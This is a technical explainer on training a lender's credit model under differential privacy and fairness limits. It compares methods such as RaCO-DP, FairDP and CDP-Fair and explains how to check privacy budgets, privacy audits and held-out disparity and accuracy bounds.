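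On Adult, accuracy fell from about 85% at ε = 1 to 82% at ε = 0.1 and 80% at ε = 0.01. About 76% of the people in that dataset have low incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would be that accurate. The disparity also became less predictable. At ε = 0.01 it averaged about 0.17, and its confidence interval was about 0.10 wide, twice as wide as at ε = 0.1.

In another test, they limited the disparity for 18 groups at once in census employment data from Alabama. They report a competitive balance of accuracy and fairness at ε = 1. Each limit applies to the gap between one group's rate and the rate for everyone else, so a lender that wants to limit the gap between the highest and lowest group rates has to train with a stricter limit.

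Privacy reduced accuracy more for a neural network with 6.4 million parameters trained on CelebA. At ε = 1, the private model reached 90% accuracy with a disparity of 10 percentage points, while the non-private model reached 95% accuracy. The private model would easily meet the lender's accuracy floor but would have twice the permitted disparity.

On the Adult dataset, the trained models consistently reached the requested disparity. Yaghini and colleagues checked this on the models' yes-or-no decisions, although training uses predicted probabilities. They prove that the algorithm gets close to a stationary point, roughly where small changes to the parameters no longer improve the objective. Because the proof caps the penalty weights, a model could reach such a point and still exceed the requested disparity, so the theory doesn't guarantee the same result on other datasets.

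Clipping can cause this failure even without noise, because it shortens the gradients that would correct the violation. In a test on the Adult dataset without privacy noise, Yaghini and colleagues required the model to find every high earner. The model missed more than 60% of them with a clipping limit of 2 or less, but met the requirement with a limit of 12.5 or more. A developer whose model keeps missing the disparity limit should try a larger clipping limit before deciding that the thresholds conflict, even though a larger one requires more noise for the same ε.

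On the Adult dataset, a RaCO-DP training step took about 1.7 times as long as a DP-SGD step. A step of DP-FERMI, an earlier method for private and fair training, took more than a thousand times as long as a RaCO-DP step. Finding good settings for RaCO-DP required a search of 200 runs before the 20 final ones, and a lender has to count such a search against its privacy budget.

### FairDP and its fairness certificate

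RaCO-DP corrects disparities that appear during training, while *FairDP* (Tran, Fioretto and colleagues, 2023) is designed to prevent them by giving every group the same influence on the model. At each step, the method makes one copy of the model for each group and updates it with clipped, noisy gradients from that group alone. It then averages the copies and starts the next step from the average. A group with 1,000 records has as much weight in this average as a group with 10,000. Each person belongs to only one group, so training several copies doesn't multiply the privacy loss. The finished model doesn't need an applicant's group as an input.

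FairDP also produces a fairness certificate, an upper limit on the disparity. It comes from the noise that protects privacy. The model's last layer turns an applicant's features into a score and approves the applicant if the score is at least zero. Since training adds Gaussian noise to that layer, the score is partly random. Let r be the largest score the model could give, in either direction, divided by the standard deviation of the noise in the score. The chance of approval then lies between

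½ − ½ · erf(r/√2) and ½ + ½ · erf(r/√2),

where erf is the error function, which describes areas under the bell curve. No two groups' average chances of approval can differ by more than the width of this range, erf(r/√2). To keep r small, Tran and colleagues limit the length of the last layer's weights to a value M. The certificate also includes an approximation error, discussed below.

This worst-case certificate is valid but nearly useless in practice. To certify a disparity of 0.05, r must be no more than 0.063, so the noise must be at least about 16 times the largest possible score. Every applicant's chance of approval would then be between 47.5% and 52.5%, so the model would be little better than a coin toss. With ordinary settings, the certificate is uninformative. If M = 0.1, the learning rate is 0.005, the clipping limit and noise level are both 1, and each of two groups contributes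 256 records, r is over 7,000 and the certified limit is 1, which every model meets.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this limit can be loose and offer a tighter, certified one. They calculate the chance of approval for each person in the training data, average it within each group, and add a margin for sampling error at 95% confidence. The certified limit assumes that future applicants come from the same distribution as the training records. Publishing it also uses more of the privacy budget. They used ε = 0.1 for its noise in their experiments, which would leave a lender with a total budget of 1 only ε = 0.9 for training the model. In tests, the measured disparity was generally below the certified limit, even after moderate shifts in the mix of groups and outcomes.

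Even the tighter certificate doesn't directly limit the disparity of the model that the lender releases, because it averages over the random noise in training. For example, a training procedure could be equally likely to produce a model that approves everybody in A and nobody in B, or a model that does the opposite. Each group would have a 50% chance of approval, so the disparity would be zero on average, but whichever model the lender got would have a disparity of 1. Tran and colleagues try to address this by creating several noisy versions of the last layer and averaging their scores. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks like 1/√N for N versions. They used 10, for which 1/√N is 0.32, though they estimated the actual error in their experiments at less than 0.001. The lender would still have to measure the disparity of its own model.

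On the Adult dataset, FairDP had a demographic parity disparity of 0.014 at ε = 0.5 and 0.025 at ε = 2, compared with 0.079 for the non-private model. Over this range of ε, accuracy was 4.3% lower on average than without privacy. The non-private model's disparity is less than half the 0.171 that Demelius and colleagues measured on the same dataset, so percentage improvements from different papers aren't comparable.

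Tran and colleagues conclude that privacy enhances fairness, since the disparity fell as ε did. This may be partly because a noisier model distinguishes less between people. In their tests, lowering M from 1.0 to 0.25 reduced the disparity from 0.027 to zero, but accuracy dropped from 80% to 75% and AUC from 0.80 to 0.59. The model with no disparity had learned almost nothing, since random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and predicting a low income for everyone on Adult is about 76% accurate.

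FairDP also needs enough data from every group. Noise distorts a small group's average gradient the most, and that group's copy has full weight in the final model. Combining attributes makes this worse, because two sexes and five ethnic groups produce ten copies, some of which may be trained on very few records.

### Adjusting the cut-offs after training

A lender can also train a private model without any fairness limit and correct the disparity afterwards with a different cut-off for each group. Xue and Yu developed two such methods, CDP-Fair for a single dataset and FDP-Fair for data held by several organisations.

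CDP-Fair splits the records in half, using one half to estimate, with noise, each applicant's probability of repaying and the other to choose the cut-offs. The cut-offs move away from 50% by an amount set by a single number τ, up by τ/(2π₁) in one group and down by τ/(2π₀) in the other, where π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the population. As τ increases, the signed difference between the groups' approval rates never increases, so the algorithm searches for the smallest change in the cut-offs that brings the difference within the limit.

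Protecting this search could be expensive, because the algorithm may have to examine the disparity at many values of τ. Xue and Yu avoid that by adding the same random number to the disparity at every value. This moves the whole curve up or down, so the point at which it reaches the limit moves too, and one random draw protects the result. The noise has a standard deviation of

2√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (mε),

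where m is the number of people from the smaller group in the second half of the data. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 0.0265 with 400 people and 0.00265 with 4,000. With only 400, noise alone could easily push a model over a limit of 0.05.

Xue and Yu prove that, with high probability, the disparity in the whole population exceeds the chosen limit by at most a small amount, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N + 1/(Nε) for N records. The first term is ordinary sampling error and the second comes from privacy. A developer can compensate by setting a stricter limit, but the theorem omits the constants needed to calculate how much stricter.

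FDP-Fair is for cases where several participants, such as hospitals, want a shared model without pooling their records. Each participant has its own privacy budget and sends only noisy results to a central server. The single random number is no longer enough, because the server has to combine the curves from all the participants. Instead, each participant builds a tree of counts, recording how many of its scores fall into each half of the possible range, each quarter, each eighth and so on, and adds noise to every count. The server can find the number of scores above any cut-off it considers by adding at most one count from each level. With 1,024 intervals at the finest level, each person affects only ten counts per tree, whereas with a separate count for every cut-off, each person could affect up to a thousand.

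In simulations, the most accurate unrestricted classifier had a disparity of 0.559. Over 200 repetitions for each setting, both methods kept the average disparity below the chosen limit. Errors rose as the limit or the privacy budget became stricter. Dividing 7,200 records among more participants also increased errors, because each participant had less data and added its own noise.

The methods also kept the average disparity within the limit over 200 repetitions on Adult and on a set of 40,000 law school records, though individual runs may still have exceeded it. These tests are weaker evidence for the federated method because they used only one server. To simplify the experiments, Xue and Yu used the groups' exact shares of the data instead of noisy ones. A lender that did the same would not have the full privacy guarantee unless the shares were already public.

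### Whether the model may use the group

Separate cut-offs require the lender to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision. Two people with identical finances can then receive different answers because of their sex or ethnicity, which the law may treat as discrimination. Forbidding separate cut-offs usually makes the disparity harder to reduce.

Suppose each group has 500 applicants, and income is the only useful feature. Applicants with high incomes have an 80% chance of repaying, and those with low incomes have a 45% chance. Group A has 400 people with high incomes and 100 with low incomes, while group B has 200 with high incomes and 300 with low incomes. The most accurate model approves everyone with a high income and nobody else. It is right 70% of the time, but it approves 80% of A and 40% of B.

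To reduce the disparity to 0.05, a lender that can use the group approves 175 more people in B, all with low incomes. Each of these approvals adds 0.10 expected errors, so accuracy falls to 68.25%. A lender that can't use the group has to treat everyone with a low income alike, so approving more of them raises the approval rate in A as well. The disparity reaches 0.05 only when this lender approves 87.5% of all applicants with low incomes, or 350 people. Accuracy then falls to 66.5%, which is twice the loss of accuracy for the lender that can use the group.

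The same trade-off appeared in the first research on private learning with equalized odds, in 2019. That work offered a simple method with group-specific corrections and a more complex one that didn't need to know a person's group when making decisions. It found that the conflict between privacy, fairness and accuracy could be milder when the model could use the group. As Yaghini and colleagues (2025) point out, the 2019 work protected only the sensitive attribute. This needs less noise, but someone could still identify a person from the other features, or infer the attribute from features that correlate with it. It would not meet the lender's requirement to protect everything in a borrower's records.

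The newer methods protect whole records, but they differ in other ways:

| Method | What privacy protects | Can the developer set Δ directly? | Group needed for a decision? | What the fairness guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairPATE | whole private records, but not the public data | yes | yes, for the filter | answered queries, after a start-up phase |
| FairDP-SGD | whole private records, but not the public data | only in the filter | yes, for the filter | answered queries, after a start-up phase |
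| RaCO-DP | whole records | yes | no, unless the model uses it as a feature | no guarantee that the final model meets Δ |
| FairDP | whole records | no, the developer adjusts M and the noise | no | the population, averaged over training noise; the tighter version assumes that it matches the training data |
| CDP-Fair and FDP-Fair | whole records, with a separate budget for each participant in FDP-Fair | yes | yes | the population, with high probability, up to a small excess |

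If the lender may use group membership in its decisions and has thousands of records from the smaller group, CDP-Fair has the most relevant guarantee. If the lender may not use group membership, RaCO-DP is more practical because it accepts a disparity limit directly and doesn't need public data. The lender should set the limit below 0.05, such as at 0.03, to allow for differences between the training data and new applicants. It should also decide in advance how many settings to try, since every run on the borrowers' records adds to the total privacy loss.

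## Checking the privacy budget

The lender's developer says that training satisfied ε = 1. The checker has to examine the training procedure, because no measurement of the finished model can confirm this. Privacy accounting gives a proved upper bound on the procedure's ε, and a privacy audit, which attacks the procedure, can give a lower bound. The model passes if the upper bound is 1 or less and the code did what the proof assumes, and it fails if the lower bound is above 1. If the upper bound is 3 and the lower bound is 0.4, the true value could be on either side of the limit, so the developer has not shown that the model meets the requirement.

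### How an accountant calculates ε

An accountant is a program that takes the noise level σ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps and δ, and calculates ε. Consider one step of DP-SGD and an attacker who knows everything about it except whether Maria's record was in the data. Because of clipping, her record shifts the noisy sum by at most C. Let x be the part of the sum that the attacker can't explain, measured in the direction of her gradient and in units of C. The probability of seeing x with her record in the data, divided by the probability without it, is

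1 − q + q · e^((2x − 1)/(2σ²)).

The logarithm of this ratio is the privacy loss. With q = 0.005 and σ = 1, the loss is about −0.002 at x = 0, 0.05 at x = 3 and 0.37 at x = 5. Values of x as large as 5 almost never occur. The losses from successive steps add up. The accountant computes how likely large totals are, then finds the smallest ε that satisfies the definition of differential privacy for the chosen δ.

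*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, gives figures for a dataset of one million records with batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. One pass through the data takes 200 steps, and 100 passes take 20,000. Rényi accounting, which grew out of the moments accountant, describes each step by a single number, the Rényi divergence:

D = ln(E[ratio^α]) / (α − 1).

The average E is over the outputs that training without Maria's record would produce. The accountant can choose any α above 1, and a higher α gives more weight to rare, large losses. The calculation for 100 passes is:

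1. For α = 6, the divergence of one step is 0.0001365.
2. Divergences add up, so 20,000 steps have a divergence of 2.73.
3. Converting this to ε adds ln((α − 1)/α) + (ln(1/δ) − ln α)/(α − 1), which is 2.22. The result is ε = 4.95.
4. The accountant repeats the calculation for other values of α and keeps the lowest ε. Here α = 5 and α = 7 both give about 5.07, so 4.95 stands.

A newer method, privacy loss distribution (PLD) accounting, calculates the whole distribution of the total loss instead of one average per α.

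| Accountant | ε after one pass | ε after 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi | 1.2 | 4.95 |
| PLD | 0.59 | 4.62 |

Both methods give valid upper bounds, so the checker can use the lower one. For a limit of ε = 1, the one-pass run fails with Rényi accounting but passes with PLD accounting. The 100-pass run fails with both.

### What a stated ε assumes

The accountant's result applies to the lender's model only under five conditions:

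1. The calculation uses the same protected unit and the same definition of neighbouring datasets as the requirement.
2. It uses a δ no larger than the requirement allows. Raising δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ would lower the Rényi figure for 100 passes from 4.95 to about 4.5 without any change in the training.
3. Training drew its batches at random in the way that the proof assumes.
4. The code clipped the gradients and added the noise correctly.
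5. The calculation includes every use of the private data.

The lender's requirement protects each borrower as a whole, but ordinary DP-SGD clips each record separately. *How to DP-fy ML* describes a variant that samples people instead of records, combines each person's contributions and clips the total. The checker should confirm that the code does this. The definition of neighbouring datasets must also match the sampling method. Privacy accounting methods usually assume that neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record when batch size is random, and by one replaced record when it is fixed.

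The third condition often fails. The figures in the table assume Poisson sampling, the independent random draws used in standard DP-SGD, so the attacker doesn't know which steps used Maria's record. Most training code instead shuffles the data and cuts it into equal batches, according to *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026). *How to DP-fy ML* says that training this way but reporting the ε for Poisson sampling is common, though inaccurate.

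The difference can be large. Suppose the checker assumes that shuffling adds no privacy, and that removing Maria's record would leave everyone else's batches unchanged. Her record then affects exactly one step per pass, at a known time. At σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is about 4.9 after one pass instead of 0.59, and about 97 after 100 passes instead of 4.62. Shuffling gives some protection, but the developer has to prove how much. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) proves that shuffling and Poisson sampling face the same worst-case limits up to a constant factor. That result limits how private either method can be, so it doesn't justify using the Poisson figure for shuffled data. The checker should reject that figure unless the developer recalculates it for the sampling method used. The developer could also train with DP-FTRL, whose guarantee doesn't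 depend on random sampling.

Coding errors can also invalidate the result. Some developers report the standard deviation of the noise, and others report its ratio to the clipping limit C. If the standard deviation is 1 and the clipping limit is 10, the ratio σ is 0.1, so entering 1 into the accountant would greatly understate ε. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions the subtler problems of rounding errors in computer arithmetic and poor handling of the seed that generates the random noise. Anyone who learns the seed can recreate the noise and subtract it.

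### The batch-size divisor

In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the usual privacy proof. The proof covers the noisy sum of the gradients, but DP-SGD then divides that sum by the batch size. If the divisor depends on how many records the dataset contains, it can reveal whether a record is missing.

Suppose the code multiplies the number of records by q = 0.005 and rounds down to get its divisor. With a million records the divisor is 5,000, and without Maria's record it is 4,999. Every coordinate of the update then contains 0.02% more noise. Nobody could detect this in a single coordinate, but a model with a million parameters has a million coordinates per step. Over 200 steps, the difference amounts to about four standard deviations. In the worst case, an attacker who sees every update and starts at even odds could tell whether Maria's record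 was included about 98% of the time. A guarantee of ε = 0.59 should limit the attacker to 64%.

Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee weakens as the number of parameters grows. In one case where an attacker detects half of the records that are present, the usual proof implies a false alarm rate above 40%, but the corrected analysis allows a rate below 20%. They also attacked four published implementations of DP-SGD, using small datasets to limit computation, and all four leaked more than the usual proof allows.

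Three of the four rely on Opacus, Meta's library for private training. Wang and colleagues found that Opacus 0.13.0 divides by the actual batch size, versions 0.14.0 to 1.4 divide by the expected size, and version 1.5 divides by the expected size rounded down, as in the example.

A developer can avoid the problem by choosing the divisor without looking at the data, for instance by always dividing by 5,000. The division is then post-processing and uses none of the privacy budget. The effect is tiny for small models; with 50 parameters, the difference in the example is about 0.03 standard deviations after 200 steps. The checker should therefore ask which library version the developer used and where the divisor comes from. If the model is large and the divisor depends on the private data, the checker should not accept the usual ε.

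### Choosing among candidate models

Developers usually train many models with different settings and keep the best one. *DC-SGD* (2025) reports that most research on private training does not account for the privacy loss from this search.

Some developers search for the best training settings without any privacy protection and use it only for the final run. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, show how this can leak information about the data. They tuned one setting of a simple classifier on 40 artificial data points, then repeated the search after adding eight outliers. Accuracy was highest with the outliers when the setting was about 8, but without them, raising the setting only reduced accuracy. Anyone who saw the chosen value could therefore infer whether the data included the outliers, however much noise the final run added.

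Even if every candidate model is trained privately, picking the best one can multiply the privacy loss. Suppose a private run with ε = 1 produces a poor model with probability 1% without Maria's record and about 2.7% with it. The best of five runs is poor only if all five are, so adding her record multiplies the probability of a poor result by e⁵, or about 148. The search therefore has ε = 5, even though the developer releases only one model.

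Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, found that leaving the number of runs to chance avoids this multiplication. Papernot and Steinke improved one of their bounds. For candidates that each satisfy pure differential privacy with the same ε, the main results are:

| How the developer chooses | Total privacy budget |
|---|---|
| Best of a fixed number m of runs | mε |
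| Try settings at random until a score reaches a fixed threshold | 2ε |
| Best of a random number of runs, geometric distribution | 3ε |
| Best of a random number of runs, logarithmic distribution | 2ε |

The bound of mε can't be improved in general. Liu and Talwar also prove that a factor of two is unavoidable even in simple settings. To stay within a total of ε = 1, a lender using one of the 2ε methods has to train each candidate at ε = 0.5.

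The threshold method suits the lender because the requirement already defines an acceptable model. A candidate could score 1 if it meets the accuracy and disparity limits on the scoring data, and 0 otherwise. But if few settings can meet the limits, the search may run for a long time without finding an acceptable model. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (2026) describes both this problem and the opposite one, where a low threshold lets poor models through.

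Methods that use a random number of runs can stop too early. With one version of the logarithmic distribution, a developer trains about 21 models on average but stops after one model 21% of the time. A developer who dislikes the result and draws a new number of runs loses the privacy guarantee. The proofs also require the developer to pick each setting at random, without using the scores of earlier runs. The checker should therefore ask for a log of the random draw and of every run.

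DP-SGD has a positive δ, so these multiples don't apply to it directly. Papernot and Steinke give versions for Rényi accounting and find that tuning may double or triple ε. For a procedure with Gaussian noise that has ε = 2.5 per run at δ = 10⁻⁶, their formula gives a total ε of about 3.7 when the number of runs is random and averages ten. With exactly ten runs, the total would be 8.4.

For a short search, ordinary accounting can give a lower ε. In the million-record example, five candidates trained for one pass each are equivalent to one run of 1,000 steps. Rényi accounting gives ε ≈ 1.5 for all five, compared with 1.2 for one. Adding the five separate figures would give 6, so the whole search should go into one calculation.

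Scoring the candidates on the training records adds to the privacy loss of the people in them. Scoring on separate records avoids this, but the choice of model then depends on the data of the people in those records. In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026), the researchers protect both groups by training on one part of the data and adding noise to scores calculated on another. They use half of their privacy budget to choose the learning rate. This leaves about 87% for a final run on all the data, because the budget is for a measure whose squares add up (0.5² + 0.87² ≈ 1).

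The developer may also have used the same borrowers' records before this project. For example, if the training set includes artificial records generated from real ones, the privacy loss from generating them also counts toward the budget. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2025) recommends tracking where such data came from and where it is used.

### Fairness steps that read the training data

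Corrections for disparity are also often left out of the privacy budget. The filter that Yaghini and colleagues analysed in 2023 processes the records for each outcome label separately, such as those of people who repaid. It sorts these records in a fixed order and drops the last ones from the larger group until the difference between the two groups' shares is within a tolerance γ.

If γ = 0.05 and 104 people in the smaller group repaid, the filter can keep 114 from the larger group, because 10/218 is below 0.05 and 11/219 is above it. If one more person joins the smaller group, the filter can keep 116, because 11/221 is also below 0.05. The training algorithm then receives three more records, one for the new person and two from the larger group, so a guarantee for one changed record has to be extended to cover three.

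Their theorem gives the general result. If training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, then filtering followed by training satisfies it with a privacy budget of

(Kε, K · e^(Kε) · δ), where K = 2 + ⌈2γ/(1 − γ)⌉.

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. For γ = 0.05, the fraction is 0.105, which rounds up to 1, so K = 3. A developer who trains at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ can therefore claim only ε = 3 and δ = 6 × 10⁻⁵, and fails the lender's requirement on both. To meet it, the developer would need to train at ε = 1/3 and δ of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

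Loosening the tolerance doesn't help, because K is 3 for every γ above zero and up to 1/3. Even exact parity gives K = 2. These are upper bounds, so the true loss may be smaller, but the developer would need another proof to claim that. The developer would also need a new proof for a filter that compares approval rates, because the published filter compares the groups' shares among records with the same label. The two comparisons give the same figure only if the groups are equally large.

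How a developer builds the batches can have a similar effect. Suppose group B has 50,000 of the million records, and the developer fills half of every batch from it so that the model learns more about B. Each person in B now has a 5% chance of being in a given batch instead of 0.5%, which raises their Rényi bound for one pass from 1.2 to about 6.

To avoid using more of the privacy budget, Yaghini and colleagues suggest that the developer either adjust the filter using public data or correct the disparity after training without using the private records again.

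### How a privacy audit works

An audit turns the definition of differential privacy into a test. The auditor makes up an unusual record, called a canary, such as an applicant with a wrong label. The auditor then trains many models with the canary and many without it, and an attacker tries to tell from each model whether its training data included the canary. For example, the attacker might guess "present" whenever the model predicts the canary's wrong label with high confidence.

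The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the canary in which the attacker guesses "present". The false positive rate (FPR) is the same share for runs without it. The definition limits the first to at most e^ε · FPR + δ, and rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

If an attacker detects the canary with a true positive rate of at least 30% and a false positive rate of at most 5%, then ε is at least ln 6, or about 1.8, when δ is negligible. This refutes a claim of ε = 1, which would limit the true positive rate to 13.6% at a 5% false positive rate. The developer then has to find the error in the proof or the code.

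The two rates in this calculation have to be confidence limits, not raw results. Suppose the attacker detects the canary in 6 of 20 runs that include it and raises a false alarm in 1 of 20 runs that don't. The raw rates are 30% and 5%, but at 95% confidence the true positive rate could be as low as 12% and the false positive rate as high as 25%, so the audit is inconclusive. With 1,000 runs of each kind, about 335 detections and 35 false alarms would be enough to establish a lower bound of ln 6. A lender could do this for a small logistic regression, but training a large neural network 2,000 times is rarely practical.

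A failed attack doesn't prove the privacy claim. The attacker may have used a poor method, or the canary may have been hard to detect. Differential privacy has to hold for every possible record and every attack, and an audit tests only a few of them.

### Audits in one training run

Steinke and colleagues made audits require much less computation by planting many canaries in a single training run. In one version, the auditor flips a coin for each canary to choose between two possible records. The attacker sees the result of the training and guesses the coin flips, and may skip the hard ones. Under pure differential privacy, each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1. At 95% confidence, the auditor could reject ε = 1 after 755 correct guesses out of 1,000, but after 600 could conclude only that ε is at least 0.3.

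Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that such audits can miss even a complete lack of privacy. They give three examples with infinite ε:

- An algorithm picks one person at random and publishes that person's record. The auditor learns nothing about the other canaries, so with many guesses the success rate is close to 50%.
- An algorithm publishes the whole dataset with a small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. The best success rate is ½ + p/2, or 50.5% if p is 1%.
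- Each record is a 0 or a 1, and an algorithm publishes whether their sum is odd or even. Someone who knows all the other records can work out Maria's exactly, but an auditor who has to guess every record does no better than chance.

The third problem, interference between canaries, is the main obstacle for DP-SGD because each update mixes many people's gradients. Keinan and colleagues show that one-run audits can find the true ε only if the worst privacy loss occurs often enough and the auditor can trace it to individual records.

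Other recent work has narrowed the gap for specific algorithms. Earlier one-run audits could not reach the known ε even for a basic procedure with Gaussian noise. Xiang and colleagues report tight results for that procedure and for the randomly sampled version that DP-SGD is based on. They get tighter estimates from the same guesses by modelling the full trade-off between the attacker's two kinds of error.

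In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly each canary shows up in the updates, instead of making yes-or-no guesses, and compare the scores of canaries that were in the data with those that were not. When they trained a model with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at a proved ε of 8, their audit gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier methods. If those proportions also held near ε = 1, the new audit would detect a false claim of 1 only when the true value was above about 1.2, and the earlier ones only above about 1.7 and 2.4, so all three could miss a small violation.

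The method requires the auditor to see every noisy update, so the developer must cooperate or run the audit. The calculation also assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and that other people's gradients don't affect them. Agrawal and colleagues found support for both assumptions in their experiments, but an auditor should recheck them on any other model before using the result to fail it.

### When the proved and audited values differ

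Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that earlier researchers' audits reached lower bounds on ε within about 30% of the proved value, under a broad range of assumptions about what an attacker can see. These results give little support to a developer who argues that a proved ε above the threshold is pessimistic and offers a low audit result instead.

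Modi and colleagues also show that an audit result can easily fall while the proved ε stays the same. They added a filter to DP-SGD that removes unusual records during training, including most planted canaries. Standard audits then gave an ε of about 0, and the model lost almost no accuracy. The proved ε did not change because this filter, unlike the fairness filter, scores each record using only that record and the privately trained model, so two datasets that differ in one record still differ in at most one after filtering.

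The true ε of the filtered method may be lower than the proved value, or the audits may be too weak to find the leak. Modi and colleagues say their measure is not a formal guarantee against all attacks and that better audits may raise it. The lender therefore can't use an audited ε of 0 to pass a model with a proved ε of 4.62. The filter could also affect the disparity check, since it may classify members of a small group as unusual. Modi and colleagues found this effect mild when the group was large enough or the filter removed few records.

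Audits can still help a lender choose between models with the same proved ε. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) found that common ways of improving accuracy at a fixed ε, such as larger batches, higher learning rates and more steps, also made models leak more in tests. The paper recommends limiting both the proved ε and the leakage measured in tests where the privacy risks are well understood. The lender could add a limit on measured leakage, but a model would still have to meet the limit of ε = 1.

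To pass the lender's model, the checker needs a privacy accountant's calculation showing that ε is at most 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The calculation must treat each borrower, with all their records, as the unit of privacy, and it must cover every candidate model and every fairness step. The checker also needs the code and logs to confirm the sampling, the clipping and the divisor. Someone who can't see these has to trust the developer or ask for a cryptographic proof that the training ran as described.

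## Checking disparity and accuracy on held-out data

On 2,000 held-out applicants, the lender's model had a disparity of 0.03 and an accuracy of 0.82. The requirement covers everyone who applies, so the checker has to work out how far the true values could be from these figures.

### The margin of error

If p_A and p_B are the approval rates in the two groups and n_A and n_B are the numbers of held-out applicants, the standard error of the difference is

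√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B).

For the lender, the standard error of the gap is √(0.46 × 0.54/1,600 + 0.43 × 0.57/400), or about 0.028. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the measured gap gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.076. A bound calculated this way falls below the true gap in only about 5% of samples. Since 0.076 is above the limit of 0.05, this sample isn't enough to certify that the model's disparity is within the limit.

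Accuracy passes. Its standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/2,000), or about 0.0086, so the lower bound is 0.806, just above the floor of 0.80.

The smaller group, B, causes most of the uncertainty about disparity. The formula adds one term for each group, and B's term makes up 80% of the total because B has only a quarter as many applicants as A. Doubling the number of applicants from A would lower the upper bound from 0.076 to 0.073, while doubling the number from B would lower it to 0.065. Even with unlimited data on A, the bound would be 0.071.

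Equal opportunity is harder to certify because it is measured only on applicants who would repay. If half of the 400 applicants in B would repay, B's rate depends on 200 people.

### Which hypothesis to reject

A statistical test starts from a hypothesis and rejects it only if the data would be unlikely if that hypothesis were true. When data are scarce, the test usually doesn't reject the hypothesis. To certify a model, the checker therefore has to start from the hypothesis that the disparity exceeds the limit, so that a model usually isn't certified when there is too little data.

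The gap could favour either group, so the checker runs two tests. The first is of the hypothesis that A's approval rate is at least 0.05 higher than B's, and the second is of the hypothesis that B's is at least 0.05 higher than A's. The model passes only if the checker rejects both hypotheses. Each test can use the full 5% error allowance, because the two hypotheses can't both be true. On the lender's data, the checker can easily reject the second hypothesis but not the first, since the observed gap of 0.03 is only 0.7 standard errors below 0.05.

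Some published audits test in the other direction. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, assume zero disparity and issue a "certificate of fairness" unless the test rejects that assumption. This limits the chance of flagging a fair model but not the chance of certifying an unfair one. The lender's model would get a certificate because its measured gap is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. A model that approved six of ten applicants in A and three of ten in B would also get one.

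Testing disparity against the permitted limit instead of zero doesn't by itself show that a model complies. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) tests the hypothesis that the disparity is within the limit. Rejecting that hypothesis is evidence of a violation, but failing to reject it doesn't establish compliance. The paper also offers more sensitive tests for early warnings, which produce more false alarms.

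With the lender's sample, a measured gap above about 0.096 would prove a violation, and one below about 0.004 would prove compliance. The actual measured gap, 0.03, falls between these thresholds, so it proves neither.

### How many applicants the check needs

This sample would have been enough to certify that the disparity met its threshold only if the model had approved 183, 184 or 185 of the 400 applicants in B. Even a model with no true disparity would produce one of these counts only about 12% of the time.

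To have an 80% chance of certifying a model whose true gap is g, with the groups in their present proportions, the lender needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p_A(1 − p_A)/0.8 + p_B(1 − p_B)/0.2) / (0.05 − g)²

held-out applicants. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% chance of a wrong pass, and 0.842 from the 80% chance of a correct one. For g = 0.03, the result is about 24,000, including 4,700 from group B.

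| True disparity | Held-out applicants needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,300 |
| 0.02 | 10,600 |
| 0.03 | 24,000 |
| 0.04 | 95,000 |

The figure for zero is higher than the formula gives, because with no true gap either of the two tests could fail by chance.

The lender can use a smaller sample by drawing equal numbers from both groups. About 15,000 applicants are then enough if the true gap is 0.03, but the lender must weight the groups by their real shares when it calculates overall accuracy. Training the model for a smaller disparity also reduces the required sample, by more than half if the true gap falls from 0.03 to 0.02.

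Demographic parity doesn't depend on who repays, so the lender can measure it by running the model on 24,000 recent applications as soon as it knows each applicant's group. Only the accuracy check requires repayment outcomes, which take years to collect, and 2,000 labelled applicants were enough for it.

### Ways to calculate the bounds

The calculations above use the normal approximation, which treats sampling error as a bell curve. Four other methods are common:

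- The bootstrap repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the held-out records, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies.
- A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a set of assumptions about which rates are plausible, and updates it with the data.
- The exact binomial method finds the most extreme rate that could still reasonably have produced the observed count.
- Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each decision counts as 0 or 1, and allows for the worst case.

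For the lender's data, they give these 95% bounds:

| Method | Disparity at most | Accuracy at least |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.076 | 0.806 |
| Bootstrap | about 0.076 | about 0.806 |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 0.075 | 0.805 |
| Exact binomial | 0.104 | 0.805 |
| Hoeffding | 0.098 | 0.793 |

The exact figure for disparity is high because it combines a separate 97.5% bound for each group, as if both rates were at their worst at once. Exact methods that treat the groups jointly give tighter bounds but take more computation. The model would fail the accuracy floor with Hoeffding's inequality but passes with every other method, so the checker should choose the method before seeing the results.

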